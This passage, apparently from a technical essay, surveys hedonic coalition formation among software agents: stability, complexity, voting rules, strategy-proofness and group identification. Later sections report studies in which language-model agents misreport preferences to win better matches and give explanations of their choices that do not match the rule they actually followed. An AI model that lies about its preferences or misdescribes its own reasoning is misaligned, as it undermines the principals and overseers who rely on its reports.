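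This example, which Woeginger (2012) presents in *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation*, doesn't fit additive values, because an agent that likes each of two partners would then like having both. Woeginger gives another example that does fit them. Five agents sit at a round table, and each values its right-hand neighbour at 1, its left-hand neighbour at 2 and the other two agents at −4. Any cluster of three or more contains an agent that would rather be alone, so at most two pairs of neighbours can form, with one agent left over. The agent to the right of the one left over then leaves its partner, which it values at 1, to join the leftover agent, which it values at 2. Its old partner is now the one left over, two seats to the right, and the same thing happens again.

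Each of these moves is a reasonable response to the current partition, and the agents could keep making them indefinitely. In a real system, every switch would take time and interrupt somebody's work. If those losses outweigh what an agent can gain by switching, the loop stops, though the final partition depends mostly on the initial one.

### Values that guarantee stability

If values are additive and symmetric, so that *v*ᵢ(*j*) = *v*ⱼ(*i*) for every pair, a Nash stable partition always exists. Bogomolnaia and Jackson's argument uses total welfare as a potential function, a quantity that rises whenever an agent moves to a cluster it prefers.

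Suppose that agent *i* leaves cluster *S* for cluster *T* and gains by it. Its gain is

Δ = (sum of *v*ᵢ(*j*) over the members *j* of *T*) − (sum of *v*ᵢ(*j*) over the other members *j* of *S*).

By symmetry, each agent values *i* as much as *i* values it, so the members of *T* together gain the first sum and the agents that *i* leaves behind in *S* together lose the second. Nobody else's utility changes. The other agents' combined gain is therefore also Δ, and total welfare rises by 2Δ. Because total welfare rises with every move, the agents can never return to an earlier partition. There are only finitely many partitions, so the moves must end at one in which no agent wants to move. In particular, the partition with the highest total welfare is Nash stable.

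The original values for A, B and C aren't symmetric, and total welfare on the loop described earlier goes from 4 to 6 to 3 and back to 4.

Payments could make the agents' values for one another symmetric. A and B are worth 3 together, so if A pays B 2.5 whenever they share a cluster, each gets 1.5 from the other. Likewise, A pays C 1.5 and B pays C 1. In the cluster of all three, A then gets 1, B gets 3.5 and C gets 1.5. No agent would rather be alone, so the centre's choice is now Nash stable without any rule against leaving. Such payments could be one form of the mechanism that Rahwan and colleagues ask for. They work only if the principals report their values honestly and can pay one another in something they value equally. Greenberg and Dreze found that payments between different clusters may also be necessary to reach an outcome where nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

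*Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (Suksompong, 2018) extends the existence result to games in which larger sets of agents can also have a value that is the same for every member, such as a bonus that three particular agents each get only when they work together. However, symmetry does not guarantee a core stable partition.

A core stable partition exists if all agents rank clusters by the same score. The highest-scoring cluster forms first. Its members can't do better, so they will never join a blocking set. The highest-scoring cluster among the remaining agents forms next, and so on. A firm could create such a score by dividing each cluster's total value equally among its members. In the example, each member would get 2 in {A, B, C}, 2 in {B, C} and 1.5 in {A, B}. Because of the tie, {B, C}, {A} is core stable but no longer individually stable, because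 A wants to join B and C, and they have no reason to refuse.

Other ways of dividing the proceeds can also guarantee stable clusters. *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation* (2012) characterises the rules that guarantee a core stable partition however much each cluster produces. Under such a rule, if two agents could be together in either of two clusters, they always agree on which is better.

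### How hard stable partitions are to find

Checking a given partition for Nash or individual stability is easy because it only requires considering moves by single agents, of which there are at most 600 with 25 agents. Checking for core stability may require considering all 33.5 million possible clusters, and Woeginger reports that this problem is NP-complete for additive values.

Finding a stable partition, or showing that none exists, is harder. For unrestricted additive values, deciding whether a Nash stable, individually stable or contractually Nash stable partition exists is NP-complete. Only contractual individual stability is easy, since a stable partition always exists and a known algorithm finds one quickly. Deciding whether a core stable partition exists belongs to a class of problems that most computer scientists believe to be harder still, because it involves searching for a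 partition and, for each candidate, searching all possible clusters for one that blocks it.

With symmetric values, single moves must end in a stable partition, but getting there can take an enormous number of moves if each one raises total welfare only slightly. *Single-Agent Dynamics in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2022) notes that finding a stable partition remains hard with symmetric values, even if newcomers need everyone's consent. The difficulty comes from values with many digits. If 25 agents give one another whole numbers between −10 and 10, they can make at most 6,000 moves, because every move adds at least 2 to total welfare, which stays between −6,000 and 6,000.

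These are worst-case results, and typical cases may be much easier. Bullinger and Romen cite a 2024 proof that in games with random additive values, with high probability, an individually stable partition exists and an algorithm can find it efficiently, but no Nash stable partition exists. That suggests that letting members veto newcomers helps a lot in making stability possible.

Simpler preferences also help, up to a point. Suppose each agent divides the others into friends and enemies, and one friend outweighs any number of enemies. We can then draw an arrow from each agent to each of its friends, and put two agents in the same cluster if each can reach the other along the arrows. The resulting clusters are always core stable, and a computer can find them quickly. In the example, A counts B and C as friends, while B and C count only each other, so the method again gives {B, C} and {A}.

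If instead one enemy outweighs any number of friends, a core stable cluster can contain only mutual friends. A core stable partition still always exists, because every agent wants the largest such cluster it can get. But any core stable partition must include the largest set of mutual friends in the pool, and finding that set is computationally hard. *Parameterized Complexity of Hedonic Games with Enemy-Oriented Preferences* (Durand, Erlacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that the task becomes manageable if the network of friendships, or that of enmities, has low treewidth.

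Durand and colleagues also consider agents that are neutral towards some others. With neutrality, a core stable partition may not exist, even if all feelings are mutual. Deciding whether one exists is hard even when each agent has few friends and enemies and clusters must be small. Neutrality is probably the normal case in a large pool of software agents, since most pairs will never have worked together.

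### Fixed sizes and late arrivals

Most of these results let clusters have any size. The software firm wants three clusters for three jobs, and fixing the number of clusters can make it hard to tell whether even a much weaker requirement can be met. A partition is individually rational if no agent would rather be alone. Without limits on the clusters, such a partition always exists, because every agent can be alone. Fioravantes, Gahlawat and colleagues (2026) prove in *Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games* that, for any fixed number of clusters from two up, deciding whether an individually rational partition exists is NP-complete, even with symmetric values. With six agents, the firm can still check all 90 partitions into three clusters.

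Size limits also change which moves are possible. If no cluster may have more than two members, {B, C}, {A} becomes Nash stable, because the limit keeps A out without B or C having to refuse it. If every cluster needs at least two members, C can't leave {A, B, C} to work alone. *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (Bullinger, Dunajski and colleagues, 2025) works out which limits guarantee that stable partitions exist under the four single-agent concepts in the table above. It separately treats the case where the cluster an agent leaves must still have a valid size. It also gives fast algorithms for contractual individual stability and, if clusters can have at most two members, for contractual Nash stability.

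Agents may also arrive one at a time, as when a firm adds new ones to a running system. Bullinger and Romen study rules that must place each newcomer immediately and permanently, without information about later arrivals. Suppose two agents slightly dislike each other, and a third will arrive who is either a valued friend of both, in which case all three belong together, or an enemy of both, in which case all three belong apart. The rule must place the first two before the third arrives, so their placement is a guess that is right half the time. With ten such trios in a row, no rule can guarantee a contractually Nash stable partition with a probability above 1 in 1,024, and Nash stability is even harder to achieve.

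Bullinger and Romen prove that no rule, even a randomized one, can guarantee any fixed positive probability of producing a partition that is Nash stable, individually stable or core stable. This holds even when friendships and enmities are mutual, and in games that have a stable partition.

Two weaker guarantees are possible. If friendships are mutual and an enemy counts at least as much as a friend, a simple rule produces contractually Nash stable partitions. The rule places agents one at a time. Each agent joins a friend who is alone if there is one, otherwise joins any friend's cluster, and starts its own cluster if it has no friends among those already placed. Everyone in a cluster of two or more then has a friend there who would veto its departure. The result can still be quite bad for the members. In one case with six agents and values of 1 and −1, the rule puts everyone in one cluster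 with a total welfare of −10, while two clusters of three would have a total of 4.

The other rule lets the first agent in each cluster decide who may join. A newcomer joins the oldest cluster whose first member likes it, or starts a new cluster if there is none. If no agent is neutral about another, the outcome is Pareto optimal, meaning no other partition would be better for some agent and worse for none. But the outcome depends heavily on the order of arrival. If A arrives first, it admits both B and C, and C ends up with −1. If B or C arrives first, A ends up alone.

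### Data points as agents

Stability can also be used to test clusters of things that have no preferences. *Clustering via Hedonic Games* (Csáji, Gundert and colleagues, 2025) treats data points as agents, with nearby points as friends, distant ones as enemies and the rest as neutral. Its algorithm starts from any partition and moves one point at a time, whenever more points would gain than lose. A partition that allows no such move is "locally popular", a limited form of the popularity that voting theorists study. A second version of the algorithm also requires the moving point to gain.

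Because distance is mutual, a potential argument much like the one above shows that both versions always stop. If friendship is one-sided, they may cycle forever. Even then, the second version always stops if friends and enemies count equally.

On a well-known network of friendships in a karate club, the first version agreed with the true groups about 50% better than Louvain and Leiden, two standard methods for finding communities. It also matched or beat *k*-means, a common clustering method, on several sets of measurements. The results depended noticeably on the distance limits that Csáji and colleagues chose for friends and enemies. Clusters that scored better for being tight and well separated were often no closer to the true groups.

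The experiments show that stability is a useful way to describe a good cluster, but they can't test whether agents would stay in one, because they clustered data points, which have no principals and can't leave.

### Clusters that affect one another

All of this depends on the hedonic assumption that each agent cares only about who is in its own cluster. *Hedonic games* (Aziz and Savani, 2016) lists task allocation among wireless agents as one application of the model, but two clusters transmitting on the same frequency could easily interfere with each other.

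Suppose A, B and C share a computing budget. Working alone, C gets 0 if A and B also work alone, but −3 if they form a cluster and use up the budget. All other values stay as they were, so C gets −1 in the cluster of all three. If C expects A and B to stay together after it leaves, it will stay and accept −1. But B gets −1 from a cluster with A and would soon leave it, after which C would get at least 0. So whether {A, B, C} is stable now depends on how far ahead C looks, which the definition of Nash stability doesn't specify.

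Whether a blocking set gains by leaving can also depend on how the remaining agents regroup. A cautious definition lets a set block a partition only if its members would gain however the others regrouped, while a bold one requires only that they would gain under some regrouping. The cautious definition makes more partitions stable, but some will last only as long as the agents stay pessimistic about how others would regroup. Lucchetti, Moretti and Rea (2022), in *Coalition Formation Games and Social Ranking Solutions*, also prove an impossibility result about stable partitions in non-hedonic situations. A firm can sometimes keep one cluster's actions from affecting what another can achieve by giving each cluster its own budget.

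## How can the agents' preferences be combined into one partition?

A game may have several stable partitions or none, so somebody may still have to choose a partition. One way is to hold an election with the partitions as candidates and the agents as voters. With agents A, B and C, there are five candidates, and three well-known voting rules do not all produce the same winner.

The greatest-sum rule picks the partition with the highest total welfare, as the controlling centre did. Majority voting compares partitions two at a time. Each agent votes for the one it prefers and abstains if it is indifferent. Leximin prioritises the worst-off agent by picking the partition whose lowest utility is highest. It breaks ties by the second-lowest utility, then the third, and so on.

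| Partition | Total | Utilities, lowest first | Vote against {B, C}, {A} |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A}, {B}, {C} | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | loses 0–2 |
| {A, B}, {C} | 3 | −1, 0, 4 | loses 1–2 |
| {A, C}, {B} | −1 | −2, 0, 1 | loses 1–2 |
| {B, C}, {A} | 4 | 0, 1, 3 | – |
| {A, B, C} | 6 | −1, 2, 5 | loses 1–2 |

Maximizing the sum puts everyone in one cluster. Majority voting picks the partition {B, C}, {A}, because B and C both rank it first. Leximin also picks this partition, after breaking a tie with the one in which everyone is alone.

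Each rule ignores something that another takes into account. If {A, B, C} splits into {B, C} and {A}, A loses 5, B gains 1 and C gains 2. A majority vote favors this split two to one, whatever the amounts. Leximin would favor it even if A lost 5,000, because it gives priority to C's loss of 1 in {A, B, C}. Maximizing the sum weighs the amounts, but leaves C worse off than C would be alone.

### What each rule needs to know

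Majority voting needs only each agent's ranking of the partitions. The other two rules need numbers that are comparable between agents, though in different ways.

Choosing the partition with the greatest sum of utilities trades one agent's gains against another's losses, so the result depends on the size of each agent's unit. Tripling C's values changed the centre's choice. The zero point of each agent's scale doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to all of A's utilities raises every partition's total equally.

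Leximin does depend on the starting point, because that affects which agent is worst off. Suppose A starts out badly off, and we subtract 2 from its utility in every partition. A now gets −2 when B and C pair up, while the lowest utility in {A, B, C} is still −1. Leximin therefore switches to {A, B, C}, although no agent's ranking has changed.

*Lark* (2025), a system in which language-model agents develop plans for several parties, avoids comparing utilities by using the Borda count. With five partitions, each ballot gives points by position, from 4 for first place down to 0 for last. If tied partitions share their points, {B, C}, {A} gets 8.5 and {A, B, C} gets 8. *Lark* also multiplies each party's points by an influence weight, so the designer must compare the agents' importance instead of their utilities. Giving A 15% more weight than the others would be enough to make {A, B, C} the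 winner.

### Popular partitions and majority cycles

A partition is popular if no other partition beats it in a majority vote. It is strongly popular if it beats every other partition in such a vote, as {B, C}, {A} does. At most one partition can be strongly popular, since two would have to beat each other.

Some games have no popular partition at all. One is the circular example from the previous section, which Aziz and Savani also use and in which A likes B best, B likes C best and C likes A best. The votes between the three possible pairs go as follows:

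- {B, C} beats {A, B}, with the votes of B and C.
- {A, C} beats {B, C}, with the votes of A and C.
- {A, B} beats {A, C}, with the votes of A and B.

The other two partitions lose to all of these. A cycle of majorities like this is called the Condorcet paradox. If the centre holds the votes one after another and keeps the winner each time, the pair that enters last will win, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome.

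*Complexity of Strong Popularity in Hedonic Games* (Gilboa, 2026) points out that putting all the agents in one group is always popular if no agent assigns a negative value to another. This grouping is strongly popular exactly when the positive values link all the agents into one connected network. The difficult cases involve agents that would rather avoid each other.

*Settling the Complexity of Popularity in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games* (Bullinger and Gilboa, 2025) proves that deciding whether a popular partition exists is as hard as deciding whether a core-stable one exists. (In a fractional game, an agent's utility is an average over its cluster instead of a sum.) Both problems are complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, so a fast method for either would give a fast method for every problem in that class. Even checking whether a given partition is popular or core stable is hard.

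Gilboa shows that strong popularity belongs to a narrower class, called PCW, and is among the hardest problems in it. The difference arises because there is at most one strongly popular partition.

These results matter little to a firm with six agents. It can put the 203 possible partitions to a vote one after another, keeping the winner each time, and then test the final winner against all the others. This takes at most 404 votes and will find a strongly popular partition if there is one. With 25 agents, the same method would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ votes.

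Brandt and Bullinger (2022), in *Finding and Recognizing Popular Coalition Structures*, prove that finding a popular partition remains hard when all values are symmetric, even though this symmetry guarantees a Nash stable partition. They also consider lotteries over partitions. In the circular example, the centre could draw one of the three pairs at random. Against {A, B}, the drawn pair is equally likely to tie, win by one vote or lose by one vote, so the lottery doesn't lose on average. They note that a lottery that is popular in this sense always exists, and they can find one efficiently when clusters have at most two members. But once the centre has drawn a pair, two of the three agents will prefer another pair.

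### Do the impossibility theorems apply?

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could turn individual rankings into a collective ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, give the standard version of his theorem, which has three conditions:

- If everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the collective ranking puts *x* above *y*.
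- The collective ranking of *x* and *y* depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning no individual whose strict preferences always prevail.

No rule satisfies all three if there are at least three alternatives and individuals may rank them in any order.

Majority voting can produce a cycle, so it doesn't always give a ranking. The Borda count breaks the second condition. For example, if the firm rules out leaving all three agents alone, which none of the rules would choose anyway, the partition {B, C}, {A} ties with {A, B, C} at 6 points each. The theorem doesn't apply to the greatest sum or leximin because they use more information than rankings.

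The theorem assumes that any ranking is possible, but a hedonic game rules some out. Agent A can't prefer {B, C}, {A} to the partition in which everyone is alone, because A is alone in both. The proof uses particular combinations of rankings to show that any group able to settle every question against all opposition contains a smaller group with the same power, and so on until only one individual is left. If some of those combinations can't occur, the proof may fail.

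With three agents, though, the restriction does not avoid Arrow's result. Three of the possible partitions contain a pair. Each agent is with one partner in one of them, with the other partner in another, and alone in the third, so it could rank the three in any order, even with additive values. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to these three partitions on their own, and any rule that meets the first two conditions makes one agent a dictator over them.

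Le Breton and Weymark find that some version of the theorem also usually holds in economic problems, where preferences are restricted too. The main exception is when the options lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. For example, if the agents voted only on the maximum size of a cluster, and their favourite sizes were 2, 3 and 6, 3 would beat every other size.

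The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, as Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) state it in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, says that a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting its preferences under any rule that uses no chance, has no dictator and can produce any of at least three outcomes. *Lark* describes its weighted Borda count as robust to manipulation, but the theorem means that this can't be true in general.

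The theorem applies to A, B and C if the rule must form exactly one pair, because their rankings of the three pairs are unrestricted. A rule that may also leave everyone alone can avoid it. Suppose that A and C each say whether they would rather be with B than alone, and B then picks its favourite among those who said yes, or stays alone. B has no reason to lie, because it gets the best option available. A and C have no reason to lie either, because each one's answer affects only whether it can end up with B. The rule is therefore strategy-proof, even though it has three possible outcomes and no dictator.

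The rule works because A doesn't care whether B and C share a cluster. If A did care, it might say yes to B just to keep B and C apart. In the example, the rule gives {B, C}, {A}, but it can never put all three together, so it can't reach the highest total.

### What a false report can achieve

C gets −1 in {A, B, C}, the partition with the greatest sum. If C claims that it loses 5 from being with A instead of 2, the reported total for {A, B, C} falls from 6 to 3. The total for {B, C}, {A} is still 4, so the centre switches to that partition and C gets 1. Any claimed loss above 4 would cause the same switch.

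A could exaggerate too. If it claims that C is worth 10 to it instead of 1, the reported total for {A, B, C} rises from 3 to 12. Once the agents understand the rule, the winning partition may depend mostly on who exaggerates more.

Leximin is vulnerable to a different lie. If A claims that being alone is worth −10 to it, the rule will put all three agents together so that A is not alone. The centre can prevent this lie by fixing the value of being alone at 0 for every agent, but then it also ignores any real differences in how agents value being alone.

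Payments can remove the reason to lie. Under a scheme named after the economist Edward Clarke, each agent pays for the loss that its report causes the others. For agent *i*,

payment = (the highest total the others could have) − (the total the others get in the chosen partition),

where both totals come from the other agents' reports. The most that A and B could have between them is 7, when all three agents are together. If C lies, A and B get 0 + 3 = 3, so C pays 4 and ends up with 1 − 4 = −3. If C is honest, it pays nothing and gets −1.

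This works for any number of agents. After the payment, an agent's payoff is its own utility plus the others' reported total, minus an amount it can't influence. The centre chooses the partition that maximises the sum of the reported utilities, so if the agent reports honestly, the centre maximises that agent's payoff.

Honesty doesn't help C much, since C would still rather be alone. A pays 3, because B and C could have had 4 between them without A but get 1 with A. B pays nothing. The centre can't give A's payment to C, because C could then increase it by exaggerating its dislike of A. If C reports −3.9 for A, all three still end up together, but A has to pay 4.9. The payments in the previous section made C willing to stay, but they depended on honest reports.

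Clarke payments also fail when agents lie together. Suppose B and C each report 10 for the other and −10 for A. The centre then pairs them, and neither pays anything, because no other partition would have been better for the other agents according to the reported values. B gets 3 instead of 2, and C gets 1 instead of −1. This is a serious weakness if B and C have the same principal.

The calculation also takes a lot of computing. The centre has to find the best partition once for all the agents and once more for each agent, leaving out that agent's report, which makes 26 searches for 25 agents. In general, honest reporting is in an agent's interest only if each search finds the true optimum, so the approximate methods for thousands of agents don't carry the same guarantee.

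### Doing without payments

In *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Additively Separable Hedonic Games and Fractional Hedonic Games*, Flammini, Monaco and Zhang (2017) ask how much welfare a strategy-proof rule can achieve without payments between agents. They exclude payments because these may be illegal, unethical or too hard to enforce.

If no agent places a negative value on another, the centre can put all the agents in one cluster. This is optimal, and it is strategy-proof because it doesn't use the agents' reports. If values can be negative, the centre could leave every agent alone, which is also strategy-proof but produces no value.

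For general values, Flammini and colleagues prove that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee any fixed share of the highest total, even if it uses randomness. Their result covers only rules that never let the expected total fall below zero. Suppose one agent gains 0.9 from working with another, which loses almost nothing. Putting them together adds almost 0.9 to the total. But if the second agent really lost 1, putting them together would reduce the total, so a good rule would nearly always keep them apart. An agent with a tiny loss could then avoid the pairing by claiming to lose 1. To remove the incentive to lie, the rule must nearly always keep the two apart when the loss is tiny too, which gives up almost all of the 0.9.

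Restricting reports to −1, 0 and 1 limits exaggeration, but every strategy-proof rule that doesn't use randomness still achieves at most 1/(*n* − 2) of the highest total in some cases, where *n* is the number of agents. For 25 agents, that is about 4%.

Another option is serial dictatorship, in which agents take turns choosing their cluster from the agents who are left. Flammini and colleagues cite a proof that, under suitable restrictions, it is strategy-proof and produces a Pareto optimal outcome. The result depends on the order. In the example, A would choose everyone if it went first, while B or C would choose {B, C}. An agent can also be chosen against its will.

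Perhaps a rule needs to guard against only the lies that agents are likely to find. Ferraioli, Fomenko and Varricchio (2025), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games*, consider an agent that compares only the best and the worst results each report could lead to. If values can be arbitrarily large, such an agent sees no gain from lying under any rule that maximises total welfare. The other agents' reports could outweigh C's and bring about any partition, so C's best possible result is 1 and its worst is −2, whatever it reports. But if C knows roughly what A and B will report, it can work out that claiming a loss of 5 will get it a better result.

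The result also depends on which values agents may report. If they can report only 1, 0 or some negative number −*x*, with *x* greater than 1, then a welfare-maximising rule with this property exists only when *x* is at least 2*n* − 3. With 25 agents, an enemy would have to count at least 47 times as much as a friend. Ferraioli and colleagues also give a fast rule with this property, but it guarantees only 1/*n* of the highest possible total welfare. For additive values, no fast method is likely to guarantee more, even if every agent is honest.

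How much protection a system needs depends on whether its agents can find profitable lies. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language-model agents reported their preferences and were matched with partners under several rules. Under the Boston rule, which favours those who rank an option first, agents that misreported often got a partner they liked better. Under a more complicated rule called EADA, misreporting often backfired, even when a well-chosen lie would have helped. The agents knew one another's full preferences, which makes lying easier than in most real systems.

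For elections, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have designed a test of 600 cases in which a program checks every possible ballot to find false ones that would benefit the voter. They have not yet reported how language models do on it. They cite an earlier study of more than 100,000 small neural networks, which learned to manipulate the Borda count fairly easily. The networks had much more difficulty manipulating instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the last-placed candidate in each round.

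### Asking a language model to mediate

A firm could have a language model read each agent's preferences and propose a partition, instead of applying a formula. The model can consider reasons that don't fit into a ranking, such as C's objection that its company pays for every hour it spends on A's page. It might also suggest a compromise, such as having A send its requests in batches.

Mediation may still need a rule for combining preferences. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a mediator that writes statements for a group of people to agree on. One component drafts candidate statements, another predicts how each person would rank them, and a third combines the predicted rankings. The third component can use the greatest sum, a rule that considers only the most dissatisfied person, or a voting method. The designer has to choose the rule, and the predicted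 rankings may be wrong.

There is little evidence on how the two approaches compare. *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Uchoa and colleagues that compared mediation by a language model with numerical aggregation. Mediation could favour marginalised groups, while aggregation tended to maximise overall utility. This is similar to the difference between leximin and the greatest sum. Uchoa and colleagues tested only one aggregation method, so the contrast may have more to do with that method than with mediation. Forster and colleagues also warn that negotiations between language-model agents can favour whichever agent speaks first or argues best. They propose that a voting rule make the decision and a language model explain it.

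A model's explanation of its own choice may not be reliable. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, asked language models to make recommendations for groups without telling them which rule to use. The models often made choices resembling those obtained by picking the option with the highest total rating, but their explanations typically described averaging the ratings. This difference doesn't matter when everyone has rated every option, because the option with the highest total then also has the highest average. But they also found explanations that were inconsistent or ambiguous, and some that mentioned additional criteria.

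In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested which rule a model follows when it has to choose. Two users rated five options, and the model had to recommend one. In one case the ratings were 0, 4, 1, 4, 2 and 4, 2, 9, 4, 2. The third option has the greatest sum, 10, but the fourth is better for the less satisfied user, who gets 4 instead of 1. Du used 1,200 cases in which maximizing the sum and maximizing the lower rating led to different recommendations, half with invented ratings and half with real film ratings. When told which rule to apply, the three models made no mistakes in 1,500 trials.

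Without such an instruction, they differed widely. The table shows how often they chose the option with the greatest sum. Nearly all their other choices matched the rule that favours the less satisfied user.

| Model | Invented ratings, nothing said about the rule | Invented ratings, model told to choose a rule | Film ratings, nothing said about the rule | Film ratings, model told to choose a rule |
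|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

A firm that replaced one of these models with another could therefore change its rule without noticing. Repeating the same prompt also changed the choice in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. Du's tasks were much simpler than choosing a partition. They involved only two users, who were assumed to use ratings in the same way. I expect the choice of rule to be at least as unpredictable with more agents and less tidy preferences.

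But when the users said they wanted to decide how to trade off their preferences, the models responded to almost every disagreement between the rules by explaining what different rules would choose and asking which one to use. For A, B and C, a mediator could likewise report that maximizing the sum puts all three together, while majority voting and leximin leave A alone.

Sometimes the group has no collective preference. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that leading models systematically fail to recognise when the stated preferences don't determine an answer, and warns that the models may present an artificial consensus. In the circular example, if a mediator announced {A, B} as the group's choice, B and C would both vote to overturn it.

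## Who may decide that an agent belongs to a group?

Ranking all 203 partitions of six agents is a lot of work. It is easier for each agent to say who belongs in one group, such as the team for the search page or the set of agents allowed to change the live database. *On the Question "Who is a J?"* (Kasher and Rubinstein, 1997) studies how to turn such opinions into a decision, with human groups in mind. For example, if Sikhs are to be the legal guardians of certain temples, somebody has to determine who is a Sikh, and people may disagree.

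In their model, each individual lists everyone who belongs to the group, possibly including itself, and a rule turns these lists into one list of members. Later authors call this problem group identification. The voters are also the candidates, and the group can be any size, from nobody to everybody.

To apply this to A, B and C, we can count a positive value as approval and let every agent approve itself. A then approves all three agents, while B and C approve only each other and themselves. So A has one approval, its own, and B and C have three each.

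### Self-declaration, consent and majority

Under the liberal rule, an agent is a member if and only if it approves itself. All three agents become members, even though B and C object to A. Kasher and Rubinstein think fairness may require some self-determination in political groups but not in professional ones. A team of software agents is closer to a professional group, and an agent may claim abilities it doesn't have.

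Samet and Schmeidler (1998), in *Between Liberalism and Democracy*, look for rules between self-declaration and majority vote. In a liberal democracy, people decide for themselves what to read and a majority decides who becomes president, but somebody who wants to stand for office usually needs a small group of supporters. The later version of their rules, known as consent rules, has two thresholds:

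- An agent that approves itself is a member if at least *s* agents approve it, counting itself.
- An agent that disapproves itself is left out if at least *t* agents disapprove it, counting itself.

Setting both thresholds to 1 gives the liberal rule. If *s* is 2, B and C still get in, but A is left out because nobody else approves it. Individual stability, which lets members refuse a newcomer, selected the same pair. But under a consent rule with *s* at 2, one other supporter would have been enough to admit A, even if that supporter was not a member and every member objected.

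The threshold *t* determines whether an agent can refuse to join a group on its own. *Broadening the Complexity-theoretic Analysis of Manipulative Attacks in Group Identification* (Junker, 2022) gives the example of four students forming a study group, one of whom would rather study alone although the other three want that student to join. If *t* is 1, the student's refusal is final. If *t* is 2, the student has to join, because nobody else supports the refusal. A principal who pays for its agent's hours would presumably want *t* to be 1.

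With *n* agents, the two thresholds must add up to no more than *n* + 2. Suppose a pool of six agents set both at 5. An agent with three approvals, including its own, would be left out. If it then disapproved of itself, it would have only four disapprovals, so it would get in.

Samet and Schmeidler also show that honest voting is the best strategy under their rules if whether an agent wants somebody in the group never depends on who else is in it. C doesn't meet this condition, because it wants to be in a group with B but not in one with both A and B. Under the liberal rule, C would therefore do better by withdrawing. B would then be left with A and would withdraw too, so A would be the only member.

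### Members who admit other members

Two other rules build the group in steps. The consensus-start-respecting rule, which Kasher had proposed earlier, first admits the agents that everyone approves. It then admits any agent that at least one member approves, and repeats this step until nobody is left to add. In the example, it starts with B and C and stops there, since neither approves A. The liberal-start-respecting rule starts with all the agents that approve themselves, so it admits all three at once.

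Junker points out that these rules often select either nobody or nearly everybody. If each of 25 agents has a single critic, no agent has everyone's approval, so the rule that starts from consensus selects nobody. Once the group has some members, a chain of single approvals can bring in agents that most members disapprove of. Kasher and Rubinstein describe a stricter version in which a newcomer needs its own approval and that of every current member.

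Under all these rules the whole pool votes, but many organisations let current members decide who joins or stays. *Disenfranchisement in Spatial Voting Games* (2026) proves that, for some populations, this makes membership unstable under every reasonable way of combining the members' votes.

### Why the axioms lead to the liberal rule

Kasher and Rubinstein prove that the liberal rule is the only one that satisfies five axioms:

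- **Consensus:** an agent that everyone approves is in, and an agent that nobody approves is out.
- **Symmetry:** two agents get the same result if they hold matching opinions and others hold matching opinions of them.
- **Monotonicity:** gaining an approval never gets a member excluded, and losing one never gets a non-member admitted.
- **Independence:** an agent's membership depends only on the opinions about it and on which of the others are members.
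- **The liberal principle:** if somebody approves itself, the group is not empty, and if somebody disapproves itself, the group does not include everyone.

Together with the other axioms, the liberal principle requires a rule to admit every agent that approves itself, although the principle alone doesn't say which agent must get in. Suppose A has only its own approval, and a rule admits B and C but not A, as the consent rule with *s* = 2 does. Now let every agent approve only itself. The three agents are in identical positions, so by symmetry the rule must admit all of them or none, and the liberal principle rules out admitting none. But nothing relevant to A has changed, since it still has only its own approval, and B and C are still members. By independence, the rule should have admitted A in the first place.

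The general proof also uses monotonicity to remove any other approvals of the excluded agent, and consensus to keep the remaining agents out. A mirror-image argument covers agents that disapprove of themselves. Sung and Dimitrov, in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who is a J?"*, later showed that three of the five axioms are enough: symmetry, independence and the liberal principle.

Samet and Schmeidler reach the liberal rule from a different starting point. They require that a group's members define the group, so a change in outsiders' opinions about the members should not alter the result. The consent rule with *s* = 2 fails this test. If C came to disapprove of B, B would stay in only because A, an outsider, approves of B. Samet and Schmeidler also require monotonicity, a stricter independence axiom under which only the opinions about an agent determine whether it belongs, and that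 asking who is out give the same answer as asking who is in. Only the liberal rule, under which each agent decides for itself whether it belongs, satisfies all these conditions.

*Alternative Axioms in Group Identification Problems* (Fioravanti and Tohmé, 2019) replaces the liberal principle with two stronger conditions, called extreme liberalism. The group can't be empty if anyone approves of anyone, and it can't include everyone if anyone disapproves of anyone. No rule satisfies both conditions together with consensus, monotonicity and the stricter independence. Suppose B approves of C and there are no other approvals. Someone must be in the group, and by consensus it can only be C. By independence and monotonicity, one approval must then always be enough to include C. By the same reasoning, the second condition implies that one disapproval is always enough to exclude C. If B approves of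 C and A disapproves, C would have to be both in the group and out of it.

Kasher and Rubinstein prove a different impossibility result. They drop the liberal principle and require every individual's list, and the resulting group, to include at least one agent and exclude at least one. Only dictatorships then satisfy both consensus and the stricter independence condition. Majority voting fails because it can admit everyone. If the three lists are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}, each agent has two approvals, so nobody is excluded.

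Giving up independence seems the sensible solution. Samet and Schmeidler observe that when a committee has a fixed number of places, whether a candidate deserves one should depend on the other candidates. A firm with two places on a job could count approvals and take the two agents with the most.

### How an outsider can change the result

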